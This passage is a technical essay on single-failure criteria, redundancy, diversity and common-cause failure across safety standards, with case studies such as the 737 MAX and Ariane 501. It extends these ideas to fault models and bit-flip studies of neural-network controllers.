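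Applicants instead use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous the process must be. The industry guideline ARP4754B sets out five levels of rigour, and its companion ARP4761A describes safety assessment methods. Level A is for functions whose failure could have catastrophic effects, B for hazardous effects, C for major effects, D for minor effects and E for no effect on safety. If two independent items would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, the designer can develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to at least level C.

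### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX's flight controls because the aeroplane's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When the angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aeroplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either was enough to activate MCAS.

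On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. Indonesian investigators found that the left sensor was an improperly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59° higher than the right. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and all 157 people on board died. In both cases, comparing the two sensors would have shown that one was wrong.

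The design passed review because Boeing had classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how the company reached that rating. A major condition only has to be remote, so it may result from a single failure. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, a design that depended on one sensor could not have passed. (At the time, the ban on single failures was in FAA's guidance and not in the rule itself.)

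The rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that they would readily notice the stabiliser moving, correct it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the expected response time as three seconds.

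Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests reproduced only one consequence of the failure. The engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with the stabiliser movement and these warnings at once.

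Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), says in conclusions quoted by AirInsight that Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. After a revision in 2016, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator but kept the "major" rating. The investigators also noted that this rating did not require a more rigorous failure analysis. Such an analysis might have shown that the rating was wrong.

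According to AirlineRatings, they concluded that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect once MCAS activated repeatedly, and did not fit a rating of "major". The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, likewise said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The assumptions had some basis, since the same Lion Air aeroplane had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew eventually switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely. But a safety argument that depends on pilots has to work for nearly every crew.

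In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells applicants to verify that crews will recognise a problem and have time to act, and to consider what happens if they do not. MCAS was conventional software, but the designer of a learned controller could make the same mistake. The designer could assume that operators will notice bad commands and take over, rate those commands as a modest hazard, and so avoid the strictest requirements.

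### Process plants

Process plants use IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to the process industries. Neither bans single points of failure in general. Engineers first assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how reliable it must be. For a function that operates only on demand, the probability of failure must be at most 1 in 10 for SIL 1, 1 in 100 for SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 for SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4.

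The standards then require a minimum hardware fault tolerance for each part of the system, such as its sensors or valves. A tolerance of N means that N + 1 faults could disable the function. With k-out-of-n voting, N is n − k, so the example plant's 2-out-of-3 sensors have a tolerance of 1, and the original design's single heater switch has a tolerance of 0. If one fault directly causes others, IEC 61508 counts them all as one fault.

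IEC 61511 requires a fault tolerance of 0 for SIL 1, 1 for SIL 3 and 2 for SIL 4. For SIL 2 it requires 0 if demands are infrequent and 1 if they are frequent or continuous. If the example plant's shutdown function needed SIL 2 and rarely had to act, the original design with one voting circuit and one heater switch could comply, provided its parts were reliable enough, even though it fails the nuclear criterion.

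IEC 61508 also lets designers trade redundancy against the safe failure fraction. This is the share of all failures that either lead to a safe state or are dangerous but detected by automatic tests:

safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) / all failures

The table shows the highest SIL that complex equipment, such as anything containing a microprocessor, can claim on this basis.

| Safe failure fraction | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 2 |
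|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose a digital temperature sensor has 1,000 failures per billion hours. Of these, 500 are safe, 300 are dangerous but detected by its self-test, and 200 are dangerous and undetected. Its safe failure fraction is 80%, so a single sensor can support only SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, the designer could install a second sensor and let either one trigger the trip, or improve the self-test until it misses only 100 dangerous failures, which raises the fraction to 90%.

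Worse equipment can score higher on this measure. If the sensor had another 1,000 safe failures per billion hours, its fraction would rise from 80% to 90%, although it would still have 200 undetected dangerous failures and would cause more needless plant shutdowns. IEC 61508 has an alternative route that uses field reliability data, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 based its own fault tolerance requirements on that route.

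Hardware fault tolerance does not cover software errors. IEC 61508 deals with these by prescribing methods of specification, coding and testing that become more demanding at higher SILs.

### Cars

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. As with MCAS, judging the last factor requires an assumption about what people will do.

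For hardware, the standard uses two percentages. The single-point fault metric measures how well the design avoids faults that directly break a safety goal, such as "the steering must not turn by itself". It counts faults in parts with no monitoring (single-point faults) and those that a monitor misses (residual faults):

single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point + residual fault rates) / total fault rate

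The latent fault metric covers faults that do no harm alone and that neither the car nor the driver detects, such as a monitor that has silently stopped working:

latent fault metric = 1 − latent fault rate / (total − single-point − residual fault rates)

| Rating | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% |
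| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% |

The targets for ASIL B are recommendations. An imaginary power-steering unit with the following parts shows how the first metric works. For simplicity, we assume any undetected fault could turn the wheel.

| Part | Faults per billion hours | Share that monitoring detects | Undetected faults per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sensor | 100 | 99% | 1 |
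| Microcontroller | 300 | 99% | 3 |
| Motor driver | 90 | 90% | 9 |
| Voltage regulator | 10 | None | 10 |
| Total | 500 | | 23 |

The metric is 1 − 23/500 = 95.4%, which is enough for ASIL B but not for ASIL C. The voltage regulator is the most reliable part, yet it contributes the most undetected faults because nothing monitors it. If the designer monitors the regulator with 99% coverage, the undetected total falls to 13.1 and the metric rises to 97.4%, enough for ASIL C. Improving the motor driver's coverage to 99% as well leaves 5 undetected faults, and the metric reaches 99%, just enough for ASIL D. (The calculation ignores faults in the added monitors.)

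So even at ASIL D, 1% of the hardware fault rate can come from faults that directly break the safety goal. Like the safe failure fraction, the metric can mislead because it is a ratio. If the original unit had another 500 fully monitored faults per billion hours, its score would rise from 95.4% to 97.7%, even though it would still have 23 dangerous faults per billion hours. ISO 26262 therefore also sets a target for the overall rate of random hardware failures that break a safety goal, which for ASIL D is fewer than 10 per billion hours.

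Designers can also split a demanding safety requirement between two independent elements. They can meet an ASIL D requirement with two elements developed to ASIL B, with one at C and another at A, or with one at D and another developed under ordinary quality management. The last option could suit a learned controller, since a separate ASIL D monitor would meet the safety requirement. The hardware metrics must still meet the original ASIL D targets, and the designers must show that the elements are sufficiently independent, which two copies of the same software normally are not.

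### Machinery

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related controls of machines, comes closer to the nuclear criterion. The top two of its five design categories, 3 and 4, require the safety function to survive any single fault. The standard counts a fault and all the faults it causes as one fault, and does the same for faults with a common cause. Designers do not have to consider two independent faults that happen at the same time.

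Categories 3 and 4 differ in what they require after the first fault. Suppose a metal press has two switches in series that cut its power when someone opens the guard. If one switch welds shut, the other still stops the press. Under category 3, the design must detect the welded switch before the guard next opens, where reasonably practicable. Some faults may still go undetected, and a second fault could then make the press dangerous. Under category 4, the design must either detect the first fault by the time the guard next opens or still stop the press as undetected faults accumulate. A common solution is to check both switches every time the guard opens and prevent a restart if either has stayed closed.

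Designers must also score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of measures against common-cause failure, including physical separation and diversity. The standard prescribes a software development process that depends on the required level of performance.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What must survive | What counts as one fault | Software errors | How designers show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
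| Aircraft: 14 CFR 25.1309 | No single failure may be catastrophic | Any set of failures not shown to be independent | Not failures in themselves; developers follow assurance levels A to E | Hazard ratings, failure analysis and probability estimates |
| Process plants: IEC 61508 and 61511 | The safety function must survive N hardware faults, but N can be 0 | A hardware fault and any faults it directly causes | Not included in N; methods depend on the SIL | Tolerance tables and a calculated probability of failure |
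| Cars: ISO 26262 | At ASIL D, at least 99% of the hardware fault rate must not directly break the safety goal | A fault in one hardware part | Not included in the metrics; methods depend on the ASIL | Two metrics, a target failure rate and an analysis of independence |
| Machinery: ISO 13849, categories 3 and 4 | The safety function must survive any one fault; category 4 also covers undetected faults that accumulate | A fault, any faults it causes, and faults with a common cause | A prescribed development process | Design category, failure rates, test coverage and the common-cause checklist |

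All four rules count hardware faults but require careful development to prevent design errors, which makes sense for conventional equipment. Engineers can estimate how often switches weld shut by observing thousands of them, but they can't estimate the rate of systematic failures this way. Developers instead look for programming errors by writing down what the program should do, tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and testing that code.

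These rules apply to a learned controller's sensors, computers and wiring as well as they do to any other hardware. Its training errors fall under the rules for development, which are harder to apply to a learned controller. The code that runs a neural network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, so a few tests might execute every line. But the heater power the network sets depends on thousands of weights, and no engineer wrote a requirement for any of them.

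## Redundancy, independence and common-cause failure

All the rules described so far rely on redundancy somewhere, and redundancy works best when the redundant parts fail independently. Two failures are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Engineers can come fairly close to independence with switches and sensors, but doing so is much harder with software, even when different people write each program.

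### What voting buys

Suppose each channel of a trip has a probability p of failing to act when the vessel overheats, and a probability s of calling for a trip when nothing is wrong. With 1-out-of-2 voting, the trip fails to act only if both channels fail, and it acts needlessly if either channel gives a false call:

failure to act = p²
needless trip = 1 − (1 − s)² = 2s − s²

With 2-out-of-3 voting, either kind of error requires at least two faulty channels, so the formula from the first section applies to both:

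failure to act = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³
needless trip = 3s² − 2s³

The table uses p = s = 0.001 and assumes independence.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to act | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| 2-out-of-2 | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2-out-of-3 | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 1,000,000 |

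A 2-out-of-3 trip is three times as likely as a 1-out-of-2 trip to miss a real emergency, but it causes almost 700 times fewer needless stops, which usually justifies the cost of a third channel.

Majority voting among three channels does worse than a single channel if p is above one half, because 3p² − 2p³ is then larger than p. No one would install a sensor that fails that often, but a program that is right on almost all inputs can still be wrong more than half the time on one kind of input.

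### The beta factor

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables every channel at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. The probability that two channels both fail is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p = 0.001, and β = 5% of those failures come from a shared cause. The probability that both fail from a shared cause is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, and the probability that both fail independently is 0.00095² ≈ 0.0000009. The total is about 5 in 100,000, so adding the second channel makes failure about 20 times rarer. If the channels were fully independent, the total would be 1 in a million, or 1,000 times rarer than with one channel.

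| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail, per million demands | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 11 | 91 times |
| 5% | 51 | 20 times |
| 10% | 101 | 10 times |
| 100% | 1,000 | None |

The improvement factor can never exceed 1/β, however many channels the designer adds. At β = 5%, adding a third channel that could also trip the heater on its own would only reduce failures from about 51 to 50 per million demands. Halving β instead would reduce them to about 26.

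The model is crude because it assumes that every shared cause makes all the channels fail at the same moment. Wyman and Johnson note in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that common-mode failures (an older term for much the same thing as common-cause failures) are often spread out over time when they occur in hardware. If damp corrodes both heater switches in the example plant, one will probably stick weeks before the other, and a monthly test may find it. Software gives no such warning, because copies of a program that receive the same readings make the same mistake at the same instant. β for software errors is therefore effectively 100%, and the same is true for three copies of a trained network.

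### Four ways to protect redundancy

Engineers use several measures to keep a single cause from disabling all the redundant channels, and each deals with different causes. The example plant in the table has two trip circuits.

| Measure | In the example plant | What it protects against | What can still disable both circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Two circuits of the same design | A random failure in one circuit | A fire, a shared supply or a design error |
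| Physical separation | The circuits are in different rooms | A fire or flood in one room | A shared supply or a design error |
| Functional independence | Neither circuit needs power, data or signals from the other | A fault that spreads from one circuit to the other | A fire that reaches both, or a design error |
| Diversity | One circuit trips on temperature and the other, of a different design, on pressure | An error in one of the designs | A fire, a shared supply or a mistake common to both designs |

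Diversity is the only one of these that addresses design errors, but it doesn't work unless the diverse parts are also independent. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance on shared digital defects mentioned earlier, requires reviewers to check this. The parts should not share power supplies, memory or communication modules whose failure could defeat the safety function, or engineering or maintenance tools whose faults could affect both. A laptop that sets both trip points in the example plant would be such a tool, and a simulator used to train two different networks would arguably be another.

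*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, Preckshot's 1994 report for the NRC, separates diversity into six types: human, design, software, functional, signal and equipment. Hiring two teams to program the same temperature comparison provides human diversity, and perhaps software diversity. Adding a pressure measurement provides signal diversity, which also helps if all three temperature sensors are in a cool part of the vessel.

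Canada requires its power reactors to have two independent and diverse shutdown systems. A 1996 draft Canadian guide, quoted by the US National Academies, warned that software could undermine this diversity if both systems used it to do similar things. The guide called for designers to compensate with other types of diversity.

No one has a reliable way to measure how diverse a design is. NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 report for the NRC, includes a scoring method, but the NRC warns that the method has no benchmark and should not be the only basis for judging a design diverse enough.

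### Ariane 5 flight 501

The Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference units, which tracked its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was on "hot" standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996), the units had identical hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

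Both units failed on the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres.

The error was in a routine that aligned the units before launch. The routine kept running for a while after lift-off, which served no purpose on Ariane 5. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and one value in the routine became too large for the 16-bit number meant to store it. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after an error like this. The active unit did so, but the standby had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

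Shutting down makes sense if the error comes from a broken chip, because the standby's chip is probably fine. Here the error was in the programming, and shutting down turned one bad number into the loss of all guidance. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for, among other measures, running only the software needed in flight and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

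This pair of units would have passed a conventional single-failure analysis, since either could break without endangering the rocket. The software also had a good record on Ariane 4, but only for that rocket's flight path. Engineers who rely on a learned controller's operating history face the same problem whenever the plant or its operating conditions change.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

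One remedy is N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Separate programmers write a program for each channel from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

The reliability expected from multi-version programming depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

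Every program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted 28th program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results, most of them intermediate, was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 inputs with multiple failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

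In one extreme pair from their data, a Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs and an Irvine program on 936. If the failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once. Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed, so pairing them would have given no protection against the Virginia program's failures.

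Some of the shared faults were ordinary oversights. The programs had to check whether three points were on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0° or 180°. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case.

Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000 for one program and 4 in 100,000 for three programs together. This is a reduction by a factor of about 17, close to what the beta-factor model gives for β = 5%. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600.

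They wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis, a prominent advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students had attacked the experiment. These critics called the programming process casual and the acceptance tests inadequate, and said the study had not used real N-version programming. They also cited a UCLA project in which six teams produced only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

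Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA project had tested independence. A NASA-led study tested it on 20 programs from four universities, using a development method closely related to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, worked on that study.

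Knight and Leveson made the stronger case. Their critics had no failure data to show that stricter development would leave fewer shared faults, though they may have been right. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment was limited. It covered one task, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

The dispute was also about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voter gives a wrong answer only if several programs make similar errors, because otherwise it detects that they disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. Giving no answer is safe only if the system has a safe state. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. A rocket in flight has no such safe state.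 Even in a plant that can stop safely, comparing answers is less useful for a trip, because there are only two possible outputs and two programs that both fail to signal a needed trip will always agree.

### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, two students may both miss the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other.

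Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Averaged over all the inputs that the system will meet, it gives the failure probability of a typical program, p = E[θ]. For any one input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

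Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on any one of these, and no program fails on the rest. Each program's overall failure probability is then p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000. Two programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times what it would be if their failures were independent. On an input that 90% of programmers would get wrong, a majority vote of three programs fails 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a single program.

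Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If the methods have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, but unlike a variance it can also be zero or negative. Programs developed by different methods can therefore fail together as rarely as independent programs would, or even more rarely. Suppose each of two methods has its own 1% of hard inputs, with the same failure rates as before.

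| Share of method A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Chance that both programs fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| One tenth | 1 in 100,000 |
| One hundredth (as chance would give) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| None | 0 |

This result is a good argument for deliberately choosing diverse methods, not just hiring separate teams. In the example plant, a pressure trip and a temperature trip probably have different weak spots. But the result does not show how much the weak spots of two real methods overlap. Designers have to measure the overlap, as researchers have started to do with neural networks and language models, or make one channel so simple that it may have no design errors.

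### How nuclear regulators handle shared digital defects

Concern about shared failures in reactor protection goes back to the 1960s. Digital equipment made the problem more pressing because redundant channels could run the same program. The NRC's commissioners adopted a policy for digital systems in 1993, and Preckshot's report followed with a method for applying it. The method divides the plant's defences into layers: the ordinary control system, the reactor trip, the system that starts emergency equipment, and the operators' displays. Analysts then assume that a shared failure has disabled the digital equipment and check whether the remaining defences can protect the plant.

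Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners on behalf of NRC's staff to let applicants make more use of risk estimates. They agreed in May 2023, with edits. The final text, circulated by Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, has four main requirements for applicants:

1. Assess whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity, in a degree of detail that matches the system's importance to risk.
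2. Analyse each possible common-cause failure with realistic assumptions, a risk assessment or both.
3. Show that each failure is reasonably preventable, that the plant can limit its effects, or that it matters little to risk. If a failure does matter and no other measure is shown to be adequate, provide a diverse way of performing the same function or a different one.
4. Give the main control room independent and diverse displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, or propose something equally safe.

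The NRC treats failures caused by shared digital defects as "beyond design basis" because analysts cannot predict their likelihood with traditional design analysis, although they can still work out the consequences. The usual conservative analysis therefore does not apply to these failures. The NRC includes single failures in the design basis because they are likely to happen at some point in the plant's life.

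*CCF Criteria Summary*, an unsigned table on the NRC's website, details the practical effects of the difference, but it is not a statement of policy.

| | Single malfunction | Shared digital design defect |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions in the analysis | Conservative | Realistic |
| Limits on the damage | Stricter for common disturbances than for rare accidents | The accident limits, even for common disturbances |
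| Equipment that analysts can rely on | Redundant safety equipment only | Any equipment that runs continuously or is highly reliable, if the defect cannot affect it |

If both voting circuits in the example plant run the same faulty program, analysts using the more lenient treatment could assume that the vessel starts at its usual 150 °C. They could also rely on one good-quality pressure switch, or on an operator with a manual power switch and enough time to use it.

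The weak point in NRC's reasoning is that an unknown probability may not be small. Dorman acknowledges that experience is too limited to quantify how often shared digital defects cause failures. For the most important systems, the staff therefore refused to let applicants claim a calculated reduction in the probability of such failures from better design techniques. Applicants can use a deliberately pessimistic value instead. The lenient treatment of conventional software seems to rest on a judgement that careful development makes serious defects rare.

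That judgement may not extend to learned components. A footnote in *CCF Criteria Summary* limits the lenient column to systems with a robust design process and places defects in any other system in the stricter column. If a regulator followed this approach and did not accept training as a robust design process, a training error would fall inside the design basis.

Under NRC guidance, an applicant can also rule out a shared defect by testing, but the tests must cover every combination and sequence of inputs and check that every output is correct. Three temperature sensors, each with 4,096 possible readings, have about 69 billion combinations, which a computer could test in 19 hours at a million per second. If the trip also used the previous set of readings, the same computer would need about 150 million years.

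The nuclear industry would like more freedom to use measures other than diversity. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed in its draft *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021) that applicants search systematically for unsafe control actions and the circumstances that could cause them, then choose any defence that was effective enough. The 2023 policy partly accommodates this by accepting other measures with sufficient justification. According to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* (updated May 2026), its researchers are still studying whether, and within what limits, evidence from this type of hazard analysis could replace traditional diversity.

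## What counts as a single fault in a learned controller

A single-failure analysis covers only the faults on a list, which engineers call a fault model. The list for the example plant's trip was fairly short: sensors stick, wires break, switches weld and valves jam. The neural network needs a longer one because its hardware can fail, its training can go wrong, and it can give a dangerous command when nothing in it is broken.

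### Six places where a fault can enter

| Where the fault enters | Example | Random or systematic | How engineers could detect it | Would an identical copy share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The network's temperature sensor drifts 10 °C low | Usually random | Compare it with another sensor | Only if both copies read that sensor |
| Processor or working memory | A bit flips during a calculation | Random | Do the calculation twice | No |
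| Stored weights | A memory cell that holds part of a weight flips | Random | Error-correcting memory or a checksum | No, unless both copies loaded the same damaged file |
| Unusual input | A cold refill cools the vessel by 40 °C in a minute, which never happened in training | Systematic | Compare the input with the training data, which works sometimes | Yes |
| Training data or objective | The reward ignores how fast the temperature rises | Systematic | Tests, if they happen to expose it | Yes |
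| Model update | New weights save electricity but respond badly when the liquid level is low | Systematic | Test the new version against the old one before installing it | Yes, if both copies receive the update |

The same cold refill produces the same bad command every time, and replacing the computer does not help. This unusual input is easy to misclassify because cold refills may come at unpredictable times, so the resulting failures can look random in the plant's records.

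Sensor data can be late as well as wrong. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test system for self-driving cars that delays sensor data, shifts sensors out of position, and flips bits in the processors. In the example plant, a correct temperature reading that arrives ten minutes late could be as harmful as a false one.

The effect of a false reading also depends on which component uses it. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests robot arms run by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One network still completed 97% of its tasks when the arm position reported to it was completely wrong, apparently because it could see the arm through a camera, which the network in the example plant does not have. But when the experimenters added 2 cm errors to the position used by the simpler controller that carries out the movements, success fell from 96% to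 47%.

A temporary fault can have lasting effects. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), experimenters temporarily locked one of a robot's joints. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot finished its task after the release, even though everything was working again. The single-failure criterion covers a failure's consequences, so an analysis has to include the plant's state after the fault.

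A bit flip in the processor normally corrupts one command, and the network calculates a new one a second later. If the controller keeps learning while it runs, however, the error can enter its weights and stay there. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) suggests that this may make such controllers more sensitive to hardware faults, and notes that few researchers have studied the question.

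### One wrong bit

Bit flips in memory and processors are ordinary hardware faults, and Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, point out that they can corrupt a network's results without any error message. The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Computers often store a weight in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, give the example of a weight of 0.15625. Flipping one of the digit bits changes it to 0.15625828, which hardly matters, but flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 5 × 10³⁷.

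Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image-recognition networks and measured the accuracy after each flip. They tested every bit in the smaller networks but only a sample in the larger ones, because testing every bit of one network with 138 million weights would have taken about 942 days. In a typical network, about half of the weights had at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Most networks had a bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than 90%.

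These results are less alarming for random faults. If half of the weights have one harmful bit out of 32, only about 1 random flip in 64 does serious damage. Hong and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) deliberately caused real bit flips in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks, with error correction switched off. In the worst of 50 attempts per network, a single flip reduced the average accuracy of five image networks from 71% to 0.08%. But two of the four flips they tried had almost no effect, because they changed bits that store a number's digits.

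Language models can also depend on very few weights. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight (a "super weight") could ruin a model's output. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag set the published super weights to zero in two models. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 3,663 in the smaller model and 4,400 in the larger. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, so engineers can't find the critical weights by size alone.

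The apparent damage also depended on the test. The larger model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 73% to 61%, even though its ability to produce text had collapsed. An engineer who injects faults into a controller should therefore test whether the safety function still works, since a general accuracy score may not show the loss.

### Bit flips in working controllers

A controller's errors affect the plant, which then affects the controller's next inputs. This feedback can correct a small error or make it grow, so researchers have recently started testing learned controllers with the feedback in place.

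Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested the network from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance product, in a driving simulator. They flipped two bits at a time and ran 400 drives for each method of choosing the bits. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested networks that control robot arms. Both teams compared random flips with flips that a search had selected to do the most damage.

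| Controller | Measure | No flips | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, simulated | Drives that left the lane | 1% | 1% | 76% |
| Driver assistance, simulated | Drives that came too close to the car ahead | 0% | 0.5% | 42% |
| Robot arm, simulated | Tasks completed | 88% | 80% after 300 flips | 0% after 3 flips |
| Robot arm, real | Tasks completed | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 after 100 flips | 0 of 20 after 100 flips |

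On the real arm, the researchers imitated bit flips by changing the weights, without causing any hardware faults. They attribute the failures in simulation to small errors that build up over the roughly 200 steps of a task. Other network designs in their study failed completely only after 100 to 300 selected flips.

Which column matters depends on what the engineer has to show. The random flips are the better guide to how often memory faults will cause trouble, and the networks did well on them. The selected flips are more relevant to the single-failure criterion, which covers any failure, including the worst one. The WENRA rule quoted earlier even requires considering the worst single failure at the worst time. Zhao and colleagues simulated something close to this by activating the selected flips when the car was already in a vulnerable position.

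Naturally occurring bit flips do not target the worst bits, and analysts may leave out a failure that is not credible. A designer could therefore argue for leaving out dangerous pairs of flips, but nobody knows how many of the driver-assistance network's more than 53 billion possible pairs are dangerous. None of the 400 drives with randomly chosen and timed flips ended in a collision. Even if each drive used a different pair, this result would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.75% of random flips cause a collision. Up to 400 million pairs could still be dangerous.

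The single-failure criterion applies to components, such as memory chips, rather than to individual bits. A failed chip can corrupt thousands of weights at once, and tests that flip only a few bits do not cover that case.

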